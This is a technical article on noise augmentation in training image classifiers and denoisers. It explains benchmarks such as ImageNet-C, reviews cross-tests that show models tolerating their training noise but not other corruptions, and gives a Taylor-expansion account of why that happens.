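# Noise Augmentation in Training and Overfitting to Synthetic Corruptions

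## Noise augmentation and what it is meant to achieve

Noise augmentation means adding artificial noise or other corruptions to a machine-learning model's training examples while keeping their labels. A photograph of a dog with added grain, for example, is still labeled "dog". Engineers do this because the inputs a model receives in use are often worse than the ones collected for training. Cameras produce grain in poor light, speech recordings pick up hum and chatter from the room, and people mistype. A model trained on degraded inputs should make fewer mistakes on them.

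Training on noisy inputs often improves a model's accuracy on noisy inputs, but sometimes only for the noise used in training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained an image classifier on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on pictures with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Accuracy was at chance level, about 6% with sixteen classes, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Both are synthetic corruptions, meaning that a program produces them and they lower the quality of the input without changing the correct answer.

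### The training objective

A neural network computes a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the expected loss small:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Because nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$ exactly, practitioners minimise the average loss over the available examples and hope that the resulting weights also give a low expected loss. Koistinen and Holmstrom explain this for squared-error loss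 in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*.

Noise augmentation puts a second average inside the first. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write it for Gaussian noise as

$$R_{\text{noise}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

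$\delta$ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The clip operation moves any value outside the allowed range, here 0 to 1, to the nearest end of that range. The label $y$ does not change. Each time an image comes up in training, the program draws a fresh $\delta$, adds it, and takes an ordinary training step, so it does not need to compute the inner average.

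Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half the images in each batch, so they in effect minimised an equal mixture of $R$ and $R_{\text{noise}}$. They did this to protect clean accuracy, the accuracy on uncorrupted test data, and it worked. Their best Gaussian-trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, scored 75.9% on clean images, against 76.1% for the same network without noise training.

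Any other corruption of $x$ can replace $x+\delta$, but someone has to choose the distribution of corruptions used in the inner average. A small $R_{\text{noise}}$ means that the average loss is low under that distribution, and it doesn't measure the loss under any other.

### The main types of noise

The table gives the noisy version $x'$, before clipping, of a single pixel value $x$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The settings come from the software library YAMLE's adapted copy of the code for ImageNet-C, a benchmark described below. They range from the mildest severity to the strongest and apply to images more than 64 pixels wide.

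| Noise | Formula | Settings at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $x' = x + n$, with $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | $\sigma$ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Uniform | $x' = x + u$, with $u$ uniform between $-w$ and $w$ | not in the benchmark |
| Salt-and-pepper | $x' = 0$ or $1$ with probability $p/2$ each, otherwise $x' = x$ | $p$ = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Speckle | $x' = x + x\,n$, with $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | $\sigma$ = 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 |
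| Shot (Poisson) | $x' = k/c$, with $k \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$ | $c$ = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |

Gaussian and uniform noise have the same spread at every pixel, whether it is dark or bright. Uniform noise never changes a pixel's value by more than $w$, while Gaussian noise occasionally changes one by much more than $\sigma$. Both are white noise, with equal power at all frequencies, because the program draws a separate number for each pixel. In correlated noise, the noise values of neighbouring pixels vary together.

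Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged and destroys the rest. *Masked Pre-training Enables Universal Zero-shot Denoiser* (2024) traces it to transmission errors, faulty memory locations and timing errors in image sensors, and associates speckle with radar and ultrasound imaging. Speckle grows in proportion to brightness, so a black pixel receives none.

Shot noise comes from counting photons. A pixel of brightness $x$ receives $cx$ photons on average, but the actual count $k$ varies by chance. Dividing $k$ by $c$ returns the count to the original scale. The variance of the result is $x/c$, which is why *Deep Learning, Machine Learning -- Digital Signal and Image Processing* (2024) describes it as proportional to signal intensity. For a mid-grey pixel, with $x = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 0.09 at the mildest setting and about 0.41 at the strongest, where the pixel receives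 an average of 1.5 photons.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from one benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruption programs, in four families, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each program ran at five severities, which produced 75 corrupted versions of the same test set.

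The noise family contains Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. In the blur family, defocus blur spreads each pixel over a small disc, motion blur smears the image along a line, zoom blur averages progressively enlarged copies, and glass blur swaps nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass. The weather family contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. Snow is made from random noise that is enlarged, thresholded and smeared into streaks, frost from pictures of frost laid over the image, and fog from a randomly generated cloud pattern. The digital family contains contrast changes, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation (shrinking the image and enlarging it again) and JPEG compression, which discards detail to save space and leaves visible artefacts.

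Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because that would make a model look more robust than it is. They supplied four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes of colour saturation. A held-out corruption is one that a developer uses only for testing, not for training or tuning.

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

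$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad mCE=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE_c$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps hard corruptions from dominating the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained only on clean images. On Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, AlexNet got 88.6% of images wrong and ResNet-50 about 71%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 71/88.6, or 80%. On brightness, the two error rates were 56.5% and about 32%, which gives 57%. Doing the same for the other thirteen corruptions and averaging all fifteen gives an mCE of 76.7%.

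That figure is a normalized score, not the percentage of corrupted images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Undoing the division gives an average error of about 61%, in line with the 39.2% accuracy that Rusak and colleagues report for a standard ResNet-50. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) usefully reports the plain average next to the mCE. It also mentions that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so small differences between published scores may mean nothing.

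A model can also have a low mCE because its error on clean images is low. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. Gaussian noise raised the error by about 47 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 45 for AlexNet, a ratio of 104%. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, the ratio was 105%. By this measure, corruption raised ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's, and ResNet-50's better mCE reflected its lower clean error.

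### Three kinds of tolerance

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted to approximate how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is accuracy under the worst small change an attacker can find. The definition of corruption robustness does not specify which corruptions belong in the set, and people who ask whether a model is "robust to noise" may have different sets in mind.

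People who train a model with noise may want it to tolerate that same noise on new images, generated by the same program at the same settings. This is enough if the noise in use is known and stable, as it might be for a single sensor whose noise somebody has measured. More often they want the model to tolerate unseen synthetic corruptions, which they can test with corruptions held out of training. Most people who deploy a model want it to tolerate real degradation, the loss of quality that arises when data are captured, transmitted or typed. This is the hardest to test because several defects tend to occur together, nobody knows the exact mixture, and there is usually no clean copy of the image for comparison.

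High accuracy on the corruptions used in training is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of accuracy on others. Mu and Gilmer (2019) showed this in *MNIST-C*, where they applied 31 corruptions to images of handwritten digits and selected 15 for a benchmark. A small network fine-tuned on one of the 15 and tested on that same corruption averaged 99.15% accuracy, about as good as on clean digits. They then fine-tuned the network on all the corruptions except one and tested it on the one left out. Averaged over all 31, accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% when training included every corruption.

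The small average gain combines large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others. Training on the other thirty corruptions raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56% to 87%, but cut accuracy on digits crossed by a stripe of inverted pixels from 91% to 75%. Training on many corruptions therefore helped with some unseen ones, but a developer could not have told which ones from the scores on the training corruptions.

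Training with noise can also improve robustness to other kinds of corruption. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise at the five strengths used in ImageNet-C. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, it rose from 42.3% to 45.2%, and to 47.1% with a better-chosen noise strength, so some of the robustness carried over to blur, weather and digital corruptions. Accuracy on the noise corruptions themselves, calculated from the first two pairs of figures, rose from roughly 27% to 65%. That accounts for most of the ten-point overall gain, so the overall score exaggerates how much the model improved on other corruptions.

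Robustness to real degradation has to be shown separately from robustness to synthetic corruptions. A network can become insensitive to the streaks that ImageNet-C uses to simulate snow and still fail in a blizzard, where snow also covers the road and hides parts of cars.

### How this differs from memorising the training examples

Noise augmentation began largely as a remedy for ordinary overfitting. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Sietsma and Dow with proposing it in 1991 as a way to regularise networks, or discourage them from fitting accidents of the training data. Koistinen and Holmstrom described the procedure in its modern form, which consists of picking a training example at random, adding random noise to the input and keeping the label. *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) cites nine studies in which small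 amounts of input noise helped. By then, *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* had shown mathematically that such noise favours smooth functions of the input. Speech engineers adopted a related practice, but their aim from the start was to make recognisers tolerate bad conditions. In the late 1980s they trained word recognisers on several styles of speech at once, including fast and very clear speech, and later multi-condition training did the same with different background noises.

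Ordinary overfitting happens when a network has many weights and few examples. It fits those examples, but its error on new ones from the same source stays high. Noise works against this because, as Reed and Marks put it, the network never sees exactly the same input twice. In one of Koistinen and Holmstrom's simulations, a network with 44 weights learned to separate two classes from 44 examples. Its average error rate was 28.1% without noise and 18.9% with it. The best possible classifier would have had an error rate of 11.6%.

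A network overfits to a synthetic corruption when it fits the noise distribution in the inner average of the training objective too closely. It may do this without memorising any example, and it can still classify new images correctly under new random draws of the noise, as long as the same program generates the noise. Adding more images or more draws of the same noise will not necessarily fix this. A validation set of held-out images will also miss the problem if the developer corrupts them with the training program, because training and validation accuracy will be similarly high. The test has to change the noise as well as the images to expose the failure.

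## Checking whether a model tolerates noise in general or only its training noise

The simplest way to test models on noise that differs from their training noise is a cross-test table. The developer picks a few corruptions, trains one model on each and one more on clean data, then tests every model on every corruption and on clean inputs. Each row of the table is a model and each column is a test set. The scores on the diagonal, where the training and test corruptions match, show whether the training worked at all, and the scores off the diagonal show how much of the benefit carries over to other corruptions.

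An off-diagonal score means little until it is set beside the score of the clean-trained model on the same test. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on corruption $j$ of a model trained on corruption $i$, with $i=0$ for the clean-trained model. A useful summary is

$$T_{i,j}=\frac{A_{i,j}-A_{0,j}}{A_{j,j}-A_{0,j}}$$

The denominator is the improvement of a specialist, a model trained on corruption $j$ itself, over the clean-trained model. $T$ is the share of that improvement achieved by training on $i$ instead. It is 1 if training on $i$ works as well as training on $j$, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it hurts performance on $j$. The ratio is unstable when the specialist improves only slightly, so the raw scores should be reported alongside it.

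Models trained at different corruption levels should be compared on the same test data. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) includes a table of accuracy by training level and test level for a single corruption. For a fixed test level, the best training level was about equal to the test level, which is useful for choosing how to train. Every model was most accurate on clean test data because clean data are easier, so comparing one model's accuracy across test levels doesn't help with that choice.

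### Controls

Every model in the table, including the one trained on clean data, needs the same amount of training. Otherwise, an improvement from extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of noise.

The corruptions also need to be matched in severity. If one is much stronger than the others, every model will score badly on it, and the effect of its strength may be mistaken for an effect of its type. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), models trained on snow and rain at severity 2 did better on mild corruption, while those trained at severity 5 did better on extreme corruption. *Noisier2Inverse* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct images from data with correlated noise, and in most cases they did best at the noise width used in training. One practical way to match two corruptions is to pick strengths at which models trained specifically on each one score about equally.

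The floor for accuracy in the table is chance, which is one divided by the number of classes if the classes are equally common. If the clean-trained model is already at chance in a column, models trained in other ways cannot score lower, so that column can show a benefit from their training but not harm. It is better to choose a severity at which the clean-trained model has clearly lost accuracy but is still above chance.

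The column of clean test scores helps distinguish noise tolerance from general improvement at the task. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) studied world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose among them. In a simulated arm-movement task, Gaussian noise cut the success rate of a model trained without noise by 41 percentage points. Noise training recovered much of the loss, but it also raised success on clean images from 59.2% to between 76% and 82%, so some of the recovery came from the model getting better at the task in general.

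### Sixteen classes and nine kinds of image

The failure on uniform noise after training on salt-and-pepper noise is one result in a larger table by Geirhos and colleagues. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of nine kinds of image: plain colour, greyscale, low contrast, blurred (low-pass filtered), reduced to fine detail (high-pass filtered), phase-scrambled (with the phases of the image's frequency components scrambled), rotated, with salt-and-pepper noise, and with uniform noise. They drew the distortion strength at random from the levels used in testing and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set.

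They then trained models on uniform noise and one other kind of image, and two final models on everything except one of the two noises, all for 200 epochs. The table shows some of the results, as percentages correct at an intermediate strength of each distortion. Chance is 6.25%.

| Trained on | Plain colour | Low contrast | Blur | Salt-and-pepper | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 96.7 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
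| Low contrast | 50.0 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Blur | 86.1 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.4 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 79.4 | 10.2 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| All but salt-and-pepper | 95.9 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 13.6 | 71.5 |
| All but uniform noise | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| *Human observers* | 88.5 | 47.6 | 49.8 | not tested | 45.6 |

On their own distortions, the specialists beat people on every kind of image for which there are human scores. The margin was between 9 and 43 percentage points, excluding plain colour images. The people were at some disadvantage. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise to cut visual processing short, and the observer had a second and a half to click on one of 16 categories. The observers also had only about ten minutes of practice, whereas each specialist had trained on its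 distortion for 100 epochs.

It is fairer to compare people with networks that also had no training on the distortion, and people are much more accurate than these networks. With uniform noise, people were right 45.6% of the time and the network trained on plain colour images 6.2%. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of this study, found a gap with much weaker uniform noise. Adding it to the pictures lowered human accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, and that of VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, from 89.9% to 44.0%. It is evidently possible to tolerate unfamiliar noise, though people come to such an experiment with a lifetime's experience of seeing through rain, dusk and dirty windows.

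Results are mixed when the training and test distortions differ. Training on blur gave about a third of the possible gain on low contrast ($T = 0.35$), but training on salt-and-pepper noise halved accuracy on blur, from 21.1% to 10.4%. Almost nothing carried over between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, with $T$ at 0.05 from salt-and-pepper to uniform and zero in the other direction. Severity does not explain this, since the model trained on each noise scored about 80% on it at the strength tested. Nor does the rest of the image processing, because both noises were added to greyscale pictures with the contrast cut to 30%.

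The noise specialists' results are hard to interpret, however, because these models also scored only 8% and 10% on ordinary colour photographs. They had never seen a picture in colour or at full contrast, and they may have failed on new noise for the same reason. The models trained on all but one distortion don't have this weakness. They scored between 71% and 96% on the eight kinds of image in their training, but only 11.0% on uniform noise and 13.6% on salt-and-pepper noise when that noise was left out. A specialist in either noise scores well over 70% on it.

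Geirhos and colleagues point out that the models trained on pairs of distortions had trained for twice as long as the single-distortion specialists, so their better results may not come from the second corruption. A model trained on uniform noise alone reached 89.8% on it after 200 epochs, against 80.3% after 100, and no model that combined uniform noise with another distortion did as well. The difference in training time does not weaken the main result, because the models trained on all but one distortion also had the longer training and still failed on the missing noise. Training on pairs that excluded salt-and-pepper noise did not help with it, and scores stayed between 5.4% and 6.3%.

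The table shows that a network can learn seven distortions and plain photographs and still fail on a noise that looks familiar to a person, but not that this always happens. The noise was very strong. Cutting contrast to 30% squeezes all pixel values into a range 0.3 wide, and the uniform noise in the table could move a pixel by up to 0.35. Rusak and colleagues used milder noise and did find transfer to other corruptions.

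### Noise against blur, and blur against blur

A year earlier, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, ran a smaller cross-test with better controls for clean performance. They started from VGG-16 networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them (continued the training at a low learning rate) on either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Half the images in each batch stayed clean, and the distortion strength varied at random. They chose these two distortions because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it.

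Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, scaled so that 1.00 means perfect accuracy at every strength. This avoids choosing a single severity. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the clean-trained model scored 0.52 on noise and 0.28 on blur. Noise training raised the noise score to 0.77 but the blur score only to 0.30. Blur training raised the blur score to 0.67, while the noise score fell slightly to 0.49. Across their four datasets, training on a distortion other than the one tested changed the score by −0.03 to +0.05 relative to the clean-trained model.

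The fine-tuned networks performed poorly on the other distortion, as Dodge and Karam say, but the clean-trained model did about as poorly. Noise training didn't help with blur, but it didn't make performance on blur appreciably worse either. That difference between not helping and doing damage matters to a developer deciding whether to keep the noise training.

A single network fine-tuned on both distortions came within 0.05 of each specialist on every dataset, so the networks had enough capacity to learn both. A mixture of the clean, noise and blur models, weighted for each image by a small extra network, did slightly better. It averaged 0.73 over noise and blur on the ImageNet subset, against 0.70 for the single network, but required storing three models.

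Blur also comes in several kinds. Defocus spreads each point into a disc, straight motion smears it along a line, and camera shake smears it along an irregular path. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16 on different mixtures of sharp and blurred ImageNet pictures. The scores below are top-5 accuracies, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's first five guesses.

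| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 90.9 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and strong defocus | 91.0 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Training on one type of blur can improve accuracy on another. Training on camera shake gave about 80% of the possible gain on strong defocus, and training on defocus gave about half of the possible gain on camera shake. Camera shake training also helped with horizontal motion blur, but defocus training lowered accuracy there by nearly three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes detail in all directions, while straight motion removes it in only one. Whether blur training generalises therefore depends on both the blur used in training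 and the blur the model meets in use.

The third row of the table shows the risk of leaving out clean images. Compared with training on the mixture that included sharp pictures, training on strong defocus alone scored half a percentage point higher on strong defocus, but 75 points lower on sharp pictures and more than 50 points lower on horizontal motion. Much of what looks like overfitting to one corruption may disappear once the training set includes ordinary images.

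*Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser, 2023) tested every pairing of training and test blur among four types, using 38 faces with one photograph each. A network trained on either uniform or random blur recognised more than 99% of faces blurred with the other. Between these two and Gaussian or motion blur, accuracy was only 20% to 47%. If the paper had tested only uniform and random blur, the networks would have seemed to tolerate blur in general. This is a reason to include corruptions that differ a good deal from one another, and later benchmarks choose theirs for that purpose.

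Transfer between Gaussian and motion blur was uneven, at 82% in one direction and 56% in the other. The paper's text says that networks trained on motion blur did well on Gaussian blur, but the caption of its table, read literally, implies the reverse. Cross-test tables are seldom symmetric, so their axes should be labeled carefully. The differences were smaller on a harder task, which was to distinguish five kinds of animal under much smaller blurs. Networks scored 70% to 74% on the blur they were trained on and 58% to 70% on others, with chance at 20%. Training on a specific corruption helps less when the corruption is weak, and a table made only at low severity can hide a failure that appears at high severity.

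### Cross-tests from 2026

Newer methods show the same failure. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, trained systems to recognise six emotions from video clips with sound. They masked the inputs during training by setting a random share of the values to zero, but added Gaussian noise instead during testing. They compared two earlier methods, TMDC and T2DR, with their own, GIML, which tries to separate an input's meaning from its degradation.

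With half of the sound and half of the picture masked, the three systems scored 61.7%, 62.7% and 67.8%. With Gaussian noise in both, they scored 37.9%, 35.8% and 54.1%, and with stronger noise in the sound, 26.9%, 16.4% and 36.4%. Chance is about 17%, so T2DR, at 16.4%, did no better than guessing. Changing the amount of masking lowered accuracy far less. When Meng and Wei trained the systems at three masking levels and tested them at a level in between, accuracy was at most 1.6 points lower than after training on the full range.

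The experiment shows the failure but does not measure it properly. It does not match the strength of the Gaussian noise to that of the masking, and it includes neither a model trained on clean data nor one trained on Gaussian noise. Without those models, the comparison cannot show whether training with masking helped a little against Gaussian noise, had no effect or made performance worse. The noise settings are also not a reliable scale of severity, since two of the three systems, including GIML, scored higher when the image noise was stronger.

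*Noise2Noise Revisited* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled cross-test, using networks that remove noise from photographs instead of classifying them. All the networks had the same architecture and number of training steps, but some trained on synthetic Gaussian noise and others on real noise in pairs of camera shots. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, measures performance and rises as the restored picture gets closer to the clean one. The untouched noisy picture can serve as the baseline in place of a clean-trained model, since any useful denoiser must improve on it.

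The networks trained on Gaussian noise also worked well on several other synthetic noises. One of them raised pictures with 10% salt-and-pepper noise from 15.1 to 26.1 decibels. On real camera noise, however, the Gaussian-trained networks gained only 0.8 to 3.7 decibels, while those trained on real noise gained 9.4 to 11.0. All the networks trained on real noise did worse on Gaussian noise than the Gaussian-trained ones, and one made strongly noisy pictures worse, lowering them from 14.9 to 11.2 decibels.

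The two groups of networks had also been trained on different photographs, and Shang and colleagues ran a further control with matched picture content. They attributed about 5 decibels of the roughly 8-decibel gap on real photographs to the scenes and only about 3 to the noise. A cross-test table can therefore greatly overstate the effect of the noise unless all the models are trained on the same underlying images.

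## Why training on one noise can fail on another

A short calculation partly explains why the benefit of training on one noise often doesn't carry over to other corruptions. When the noise is weak, training with it is nearly the same as training on clean data with an added penalty on the network's sensitivity in the directions in which the noise moves the input. The penalty doesn't reduce sensitivity in other directions, and the network may even become more sensitive there.

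### From added noise to a penalty

Take one training example and write $\ell(x)$ for its loss as a function of the input $x$, with the label and the weights fixed. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and adding noise $\delta$ moves that point a little. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss at the new point:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

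Here $g$ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the pixel values change.

The next step is to average over the noise. Suppose that it has mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of the noise at each pixel, and the other entries show how the noise at two pixels varies together. The slope term averages to zero because the noise pushes the loss down as much as up. The last term does not, because it is a sum of terms $H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$, and the average of $\delta_i\delta_j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}$. The result is

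$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big]\approx \ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For white noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel, the added term is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the form that Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, give for a general loss.

Any covariance matrix splits into perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with its own noise variance $\lambda_k$. In those terms the penalty is

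$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)=\tfrac12\sum_k \lambda_k\,u_k^\top H\,u_k$$

The quantity $u_k^\top H u_k$ is the curvature of the loss along direction $u_k$. If the noise has no variance along $u_k$, then $\lambda_k=0$ and that direction adds nothing to the penalty, however strongly the loss curves along it.

With squared error, $\ell=(f(x)-y)^2$, the penalty has two parts:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)=\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f+(f-y)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\nabla^2 f)$$

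The part with $\nabla f$ is the squared slope of the network's output, weighted by the noise variance in each direction. It is never negative, and flattening the output along the noisy directions reduces it. The part with $f-y$ can have either sign, but Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it drops out at the minimum when the noise is weak and white. Without noise, the best output at $x$ is the average label there, and weak noise shifts that optimum only by order $\sigma^2$. The average of $f-y$ is therefore also of order $\sigma^2$, and multiplying it by the noise variance gives a negligible term of order $\sigma^4$.

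That leaves a penalty on squared slopes, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation and discourages steep functions. Bishop credits Webb (1993) with the earlier formula that contains both parts. The same argument works for correlated noise if the noise covariance $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2 I$.

Bishop also covers cross-entropy. Suppose a network computes a score $a(x)$ and converts it to a probability $p$ with the logistic function. Bishop's penalty, rewritten in terms of the score, is then $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\nabla a^\top\Sigma\,\nabla a$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. Weak noise therefore mostly affects training on examples near the boundary between classes.

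If noise acts as a slope penalty, adding the penalty directly should work about as well. Rifai and colleagues compared the two on small networks that classify handwritten digits. On the MNIST digits, the error rate was 1.82% with neither, 1.33% with Gaussian noise and 1.31% with a direct slope penalty. On a set of postal digits, the rate was 5.74% with neither and 4.85% with either method.

### A worked example with two features

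*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty formula is exact for a linear model with squared error, for any noise strength and covariance. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so there are no higher-order terms to neglect.

Let the target $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model sees two features, each equal to $y$ plus its own independent noise of variance 0.1, and it outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If the total noise variances of the features are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the expected squared error is

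$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2+v_1w_1^2+v_2w_2^2$$

The first square measures how far the output would be from the target without any noise, and the other two terms measure the noise that reaches the output. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best weights:

$$w_i=\frac{1/v_i}{1+1/v_1+1/v_2}$$

With clean training data, both variances are 0.1 and both weights are $10/21$, or 0.476. Adding noise of variance 1 to feature 1 during training raises $v_1$ to 1.1 and changes the weights to 0.076 and 0.840. The table gives each model's expected squared error on clean test data and on test data with noise of variance 1 added to either feature.

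| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clean test | Noise on feature 1 | Noise on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Noise on feature 1 | 0.076 | 0.840 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.783 |
| Half the examples with each noise | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.083 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

Training with noise on feature 1 makes the model rely on feature 2. This cuts the error from 0.274 to 0.084 when the test data has the same noise, but raises it from 0.274 to 0.783 when the noise is on feature 2 instead. More training data would not change the result, because the model is already the best linear solution to its training problem.

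The damage also appears when the model is used as a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of its output. With normally distributed noise, the clean-trained model gets 3.4% of examples wrong when either feature is noisy. Training with noise on feature 1 lowers the error rate to 0.05% for that same noise but raises it to 14.9% for noise on feature 2.

Training on both noises is safer, but the gain is small. Squared error falls only from 0.274 to 0.231, and classification error doesn't fall at all. The two weights are equal, as they were after clean training, so every output keeps the same sign and only moves closer to zero. A linear model uses the same weights for every input, so it can't adapt to whichever feature is noisy. A nonlinear network can adapt, for example by relying more on the feature closer to $+1$ or $-1$, which may be why Dodge and Karam's single network did nearly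 as well on noise and blur as the two specialists.

### Noise in the shape of a corruption

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of noise direction in a small image network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The researchers showed the network clean pictures and modified copies, for example with motion blur, and recorded how the modification changed the activations (the numbers a layer passes on) in its second layer. They calculated a covariance matrix from these changes. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the activations and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. For comparison, they did the same with white noise of equal total variance.

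On motion blur at severity 4, accuracy was 30% without noise, 29% with white noise and 64% with noise shaped like the blur. For rotated pictures, the figures were 28%, 30% and 63%. Both kinds of noise had the same total variance, so the improvement came from the directions of the noise, not its strength.

When Preble and colleagues took the noise covariance from one modification and tested on another, most pairings did little or no better than using no noise. The clearest exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, which each helped with the other. The covariance from snow also helped with changes in brightness. The penalty formula predicts this pattern if different corruptions move the activations in different directions. However, these tests used one small network, and the noise was inside the network, not in its input.

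### Where the approximation breaks down

The Taylor expansion is accurate only when the noise is so weak that the loss is nearly quadratic over the distance the noise moves the input. Much of the noise in robustness research is far stronger than that. Rifai and colleagues extended the expansion to stronger noise by adding terms that grow with $\sigma^4$. These terms also depend on higher moments of the noise, which reflect properties such as how often it takes extreme values, so two noises with the same covariance can affect training differently.

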